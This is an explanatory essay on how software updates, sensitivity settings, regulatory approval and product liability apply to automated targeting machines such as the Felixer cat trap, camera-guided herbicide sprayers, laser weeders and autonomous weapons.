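New software can invalidate old results. In the first Powerheart trial, the researchers excluded the first 15 of 156 patients because the rhythm-detection software changed after they were studied. Later models kept the same algorithm, so the manufacturer could combine data from 17 years of rescues.

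The Felixer's software had 11 upgrades during the Sturt trial, making 12 versions. If each version were judged separately, the 4,642 trap-nights would average only about 390 per version. A version with no wrong firings in 390 nights could still fire wrongly once in 130 nights. Treating all the nights as evidence about the latest version assumes that none of the upgrades made wrong firings more likely.

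Developers can recover much of the old evidence by storing the raw sensor data and running the new software on it. They then need to review only the cases where the two versions decide differently. If the new version acts in only some of the cases where the old one did, it can't have added any wrong actions on those recordings, but developers have to measure missed targets again. If it acts in new cases, people must check what the objects in those cases were.

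Replaying old data doesn't work if the update also changes the sensor. Recordings from the Felixer's four laser beams can't test a camera, although the photographs taken alongside them might help. Replay also can't show how an update affects what happens after the trap identifies a target, such as whether a slower trigger lets the gel miss the cat. A software fault in Sturt delayed firing by 60 milliseconds, and the gel didn't reach a collared cat that the trap had correctly identified. After an update that could affect timing, the operators need to fire the actuator at a dummy. Moseby and colleagues did this at the beginning and end of their trial by pushing a plastic cat in front of each trap.

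## Who approves the definition, and who answers for a wrong action?

A test result applies to one version of a machine at one setting. After approval, the manufacturer may update the software or the operator may change the setting, and either change can alter what the machine acts on. Approval regimes differ in how much they control these changes. When a wrong action does harm, it can be hard to say which of the people who shaped the definition should be liable.

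### From the developer to the cab

| Who | Felixer in New South Wales | Camera-guided sprayer in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and labellers | Choose the beam conditions, or the pictures that teach the camera what a cat is | Mark training pictures as weed, crop or neither |
| Manufacturer | Designs the modes and upgrades the software | Sets the threshold behind each setting and updates the software |
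| Regulator | Approves the target species and the places where people may use the poison | Approves the crops and doses for each herbicide |
| Landholder or farmer | Consents to the trap | Picks the field and the herbicide |
| Operator | Chooses the mode and levels the ground | Chooses the setting on the day |

One company can fill several of these roles. According to *Feral cat management tool*, users lease Felixer traps from the supplier, Thylation, so a trap usually belongs to the supplier and not to the person who sets it up.

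### A trap approved through its poison

Australia's pesticide authority registered the Felixer in late 2022, partway through the Sturt trial. Until then, people could use it only under trial permits. The NSW Environment Protection Authority's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge Trial) Order 2020* (2020) required written approval from the parks service for every location. Users had to sign an indemnity form, which normally shifts the cost of a claim to the signer. They also had to report any non-target animal that the poison killed.

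The NSW Environment Protection Authority's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* (2022) replaced those rules, dropping the indemnity form and the duty to report non-target deaths. Before handing over any cartridges, a trained control officer must assess whether the user and the place are suitable. The user must complete the supplier's training course and give 72 hours' notice to every landholder with a boundary within a kilometre, with advice to restrain pets. An individual who breaks the order faces a fine of up to A$60,000, and a company up to A$120,000.

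The order defines a Felixer as the grooming trap that one named company developed and another supplies. It doesn't mention a software version or a mode. A trap with four laser beams and a trap with a camera are therefore the same device in law, as were traps running any of the 12 software versions used during the Sturt trial.

The state's parks service filled part of this gap by allowing only the conservative mode for the first 24 months of the trial. When it lifted the condition, the target profile changed without any change to the approved device, and the traps fired more readily at both cats and kangaroos.

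A later rule has the same gap. In March 2025 the *Government Gazette of the State of New South Wales* (2025) published special conditions for a fenced reserve at Yiraaldiya National Park. They make the usual two-week trial without poison and its 0.5% error limit legally binding, but they don't require staff to use the same mode during the trial and afterwards. Suppose 1,000 kangaroos, and nothing else, walked past a trap like those in Sturt. It would wrongly target about four in conservative mode and pass, but about 22 in standard mode and fail. Staff could therefore pass the trial in conservative mode and then arm the trap in standard mode, unless the poison's label or the officer's risk assessment forbade it. Naming the mode and software version in the approval would prevent this.

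Other conditions at Yiraaldiya do not depend on how well the software performs. Staff may load at most ten cartridges into a Felixer, which holds 20, so the trap can dose no more than ten animals before someone refills it. They may place traps as close as 20 metres to a home instead of the usual 150, but only inside a predator-proof fence that they inspect every day.

Approval also varies between states. According to Dempster's *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria*, Victoria allows the trap only on specified Crown land, and a senior public land manager must apply for a permit.

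### What herbicide rules credit

American pesticide law requires herbicides to be registered and prohibits using them in ways that contradict their labels, which cover matters such as the crop, dose and timing. The software that decides where the herbicide goes doesn't have to be registered. Neither does a laser weeder, because the law treats it as a device, though its maker must not make false claims about it.

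The points that the US Environmental Protection Agency gives for spraying less land matter because some labels require farmers to earn a minimum number for measures that reduce runoff. EPA's *Mitigation Menu* (2025) lists "smart sprayer" among the ways to earn them:

| Share of the field left untreated | Points |
|---|---:|
| 10% to under 30% | 2 |
| 30% to under 60% | 3 |
| 60% or more | 4 |

A stricter limit on an individual label overrides the menu. EPA asks for no runoff measures for treatments of less than 1,000 square feet (93 square metres), because runoff from an area that small is likely to carry little herbicide to other species.

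These points depend only on area. A sprayer that leaves 40% of a field untreated earns three points whether that ground was clean or full of weeds the camera missed. This makes sense for runoff, since the harm depends on how much herbicide goes onto the land, but the points don't measure how well the machine recognises weeds.

The sprayer's sensitivity setting can also affect whether a farmer complies with the label. Suppose a farmer needs three points from the sprayer to meet the label's terms and expects to leave 35% of the field untreated on the medium setting. If the farmer switches to the highest setting and leaves only 25% untreated, the sprayer earns two points and the farmer may have violated the label. The farmer won't know the exact untreated share until the end of the pass.

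### Learned safety functions in Europe

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is about preventing injuries. It defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The regulation will take effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks.

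Manufacturers can assess many kinds of machine themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess a safety component if it uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". On a laser weeder, this could apply to a camera system that has learned to recognise people and cuts the laser's power when someone comes near. It would not apply to the network that distinguishes potatoes from beet, as long as a mistake there could only kill a plant.

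The word "self-evolving" is ambiguous. It could cover only software that keeps learning in use, or it could also include networks that learned their behaviour from data but stopped learning before they left the factory. Most of the classifiers in these machines are of the second kind. Industry associations asked for the outside assessments to start at least 24 months after the official guide to the law covers the topic. The European trade union confederation ETUC opposed any delay.

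The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of duties for the same machines. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves those duties into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write the detailed requirements, which will cover matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents, and are to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in other products start on the same date, a year later than first planned. KAN, a German body concerned with safety standards, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery change was long contentious and came at short notice.

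For up to 18 months, manufacturers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements without the detailed ones for AI. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist under the regulation yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, once the EU has recognised some.

The AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for purposes such as quality control or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that picks clear bottles off a belt would normally fall outside the definition of a safety component. If the same network also has to remove lithium batteries before they reach a shredder, a missed battery could start a fire, and the plant would have a hard time calling that quality control. (To be high-risk, the system or the machine it belongs to must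 also require an outside assessment.)

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it makes the machine more dangerous, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures. A farmer who moves the laser weeder's threshold within the range on the screen has not made a substantial modification, because the manufacturer foresaw the change and provided the control. Installing home-made software that lets the laser fire outside its guard might count as one.

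### Reviewing a weapon that changes

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, which governments approve themselves. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. No international body checks these reviews, and governments rarely publish them.

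The treaty doesn't say when an updated weapon becomes a new one. If an air force adds a type of radar to the Harpy's signal library, the airframe and warhead stay the same, but the weapon will attack things it would previously have ignored. A government that reviews only new hardware would miss this change, but it might not be able to keep up with reviewing every update. The Felixer's software changed about every 12 weeks during the Sturt trial, and an army at war may update its weapons' software much more often.

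A reasonable compromise is for the original review to list the changes that require a new review, such as a new type of target, a lower confidence threshold, a different sensor or a move from sea to land. A faster processor might need only a technical test. American policy on autonomous weapons already requires engineers to repeat earlier tests after a software change to check that the safety features still work. Such tests can show that the weapon still follows its target profile, but a lawyer has to decide whether a new profile is lawful.

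Reviewers also can't foresee every place where an army will use a weapon. No one reviewing the Patriot's broad criteria at purchase could have known which anti-radiation missiles Iraq would have in 2003, or how many friendly aircraft would be flying nearby. Somebody needed to check the criteria again before the battery went to Kuwait.

A weapon that keeps learning after launch is even harder to review, because the version that strikes did not exist when the lawyers reviewed it. The ICRC warns that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, and existing law forbids weapons of that kind. Designers could avoid much of this problem by freezing the target profile before launch and letting the weapon learn only other tasks, such as navigation.

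### Product liability after an update

European law on defective products has rested on a 1985 directive that left doubt about whether software on its own was a product. The directive also let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that a defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale.

A new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer remains liable for a defect that comes from a later update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one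 is likely and the technical evidence makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose a laser weeder passes all its tests in 2027, and an update in 2029 makes it fail to detect people in rain jackets. Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer could argue that the machine had no defect when it was sold, but the new rules remove that defence.

Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by the same date. If a government is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company, so the country where the accident happens may matter for some time.

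The directive leaves out property that people use only for work, so it would cover a farmworker's burned hand but not the farmer's beets killed by mistake. If someone sold a trap like the Felixer in Europe, a family could probably claim for a poisoned pet, but a shepherd could not claim for a working dog. For crop losses, farmers have to rely on their contract with the supplier, so it matters whether the contract states an error rate.

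### Two claims that produced money

Few claims over wrong actions have produced a public result. In 1979 a robot that fetched parts at a Ford casting plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, who had gone into the storage racks to get parts by hand. His family argued that the robot lacked safety devices, including a sound to warn people it was near. In 1983 a jury found fault with the robot's design and ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million. That finding did not depend on whether the robot had recognised Williams.

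In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Relatives of people who died sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected both sets of claims. It held that the armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to people they direct force against in combat, even by mistake, and it extended this protection to the companies. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $250,000 per victim, without admitting legal liability.

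The manufacturer therefore paid for the factory robot's wrong action, and the government paid for the warship's. If other courts follow *Koohi*, companies that make targeting software will have little reason to fear lawsuits from the people it wrongly selects. The armed forces that buy the software would have to press the companies to reduce errors. No court appears to have ruled yet on a case in which a camera-guided machine hit a crop or an animal by mistake.

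### When the user loosens the threshold

Suppose a park ranger switches a trap from conservative to standard, and it poisons a protected animal that it would otherwise have spared. The software worked as designed, and the ranger used a setting that the supplier provided.

One argument for making the operator pay for harm is that the operator gains from the looser setting and knows the site. A ranger can find out whether kangaroos use the track, and a farmer knows whether the crop tolerates the herbicide. Suppose the looser setting is worth $300 a season to the operator and adds $500 of expected harm to others. An operator who has to pay for that harm will not loosen the setting. If the manufacturer pays instead, the operator gains $300 by loosening it, and the manufacturer has to recover the $500 from all its customers. The manufacturer might then remove the looser setting, which in Sturt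 would have meant firing on about half as many cats.

The New South Wales *Pesticides Act 1999* already makes the person who uses a pesticide answerable for certain harms, with offences for harming protected or companion animals and for damaging property through pesticide use.

The argument for making the manufacturer pay starts with its better knowledge of what each setting does. In Sturt, a trap that met 1,000 kangaroos and 200 cats would have fired on about 40 more cats and 18 more kangaroos on the standard setting than on the conservative one. Those rates came from a 30-month trial, whereas a new user sees only the names of the modes. Pedler and colleagues report that an online system gathers records from Felixers across Australia, and a supplier with access to such data is much better placed than any one ranger to work out what a setting does. If the operator in the example above believes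 that the looser setting adds $100 of harm when it actually adds $500, they will choose it even when liable for all the harm. The manufacturer could cheaply prevent that mistake by printing a table of the rates for each setting.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that test, liability depends on what the manufacturer has disclosed. If it publishes error rates for each setting and each protected class, an operator who loosens the threshold has made an informed choice and should answer for it. If it offers only a scale from "lowest" to "highest" and can change the thresholds behind it, as John Deere can, the manufacturer should pay most of the cost, because the operator could not properly assess the choice. An operator who ignores a condition of use, such as levelling the ground or keeping traps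 away from dingo pups, should pay regardless of what the screen showed.

The injured person shouldn't have to wait while the manufacturer and the operator argue over responsibility. Under the new European directive, if a defect and the operator's carelessness together cause an injury, the victim can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover a share from the operator. This rule applies only if the machine is defective. A setting could be a defect if it made the machine less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the use of a setting it supplied was unforeseeable.

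Either side in a dispute over a wrong action would need a record of the software version, the threshold in force, the sensor data and who last changed the setting. The Felixer photographs everything that sets off its sensors, which provides part of that record. If a sprayer stores only a map of where it sprayed, neither side could tell from it whether a crop plant died because of the classifier, the farmer's choice of setting or a nozzle that closed late.
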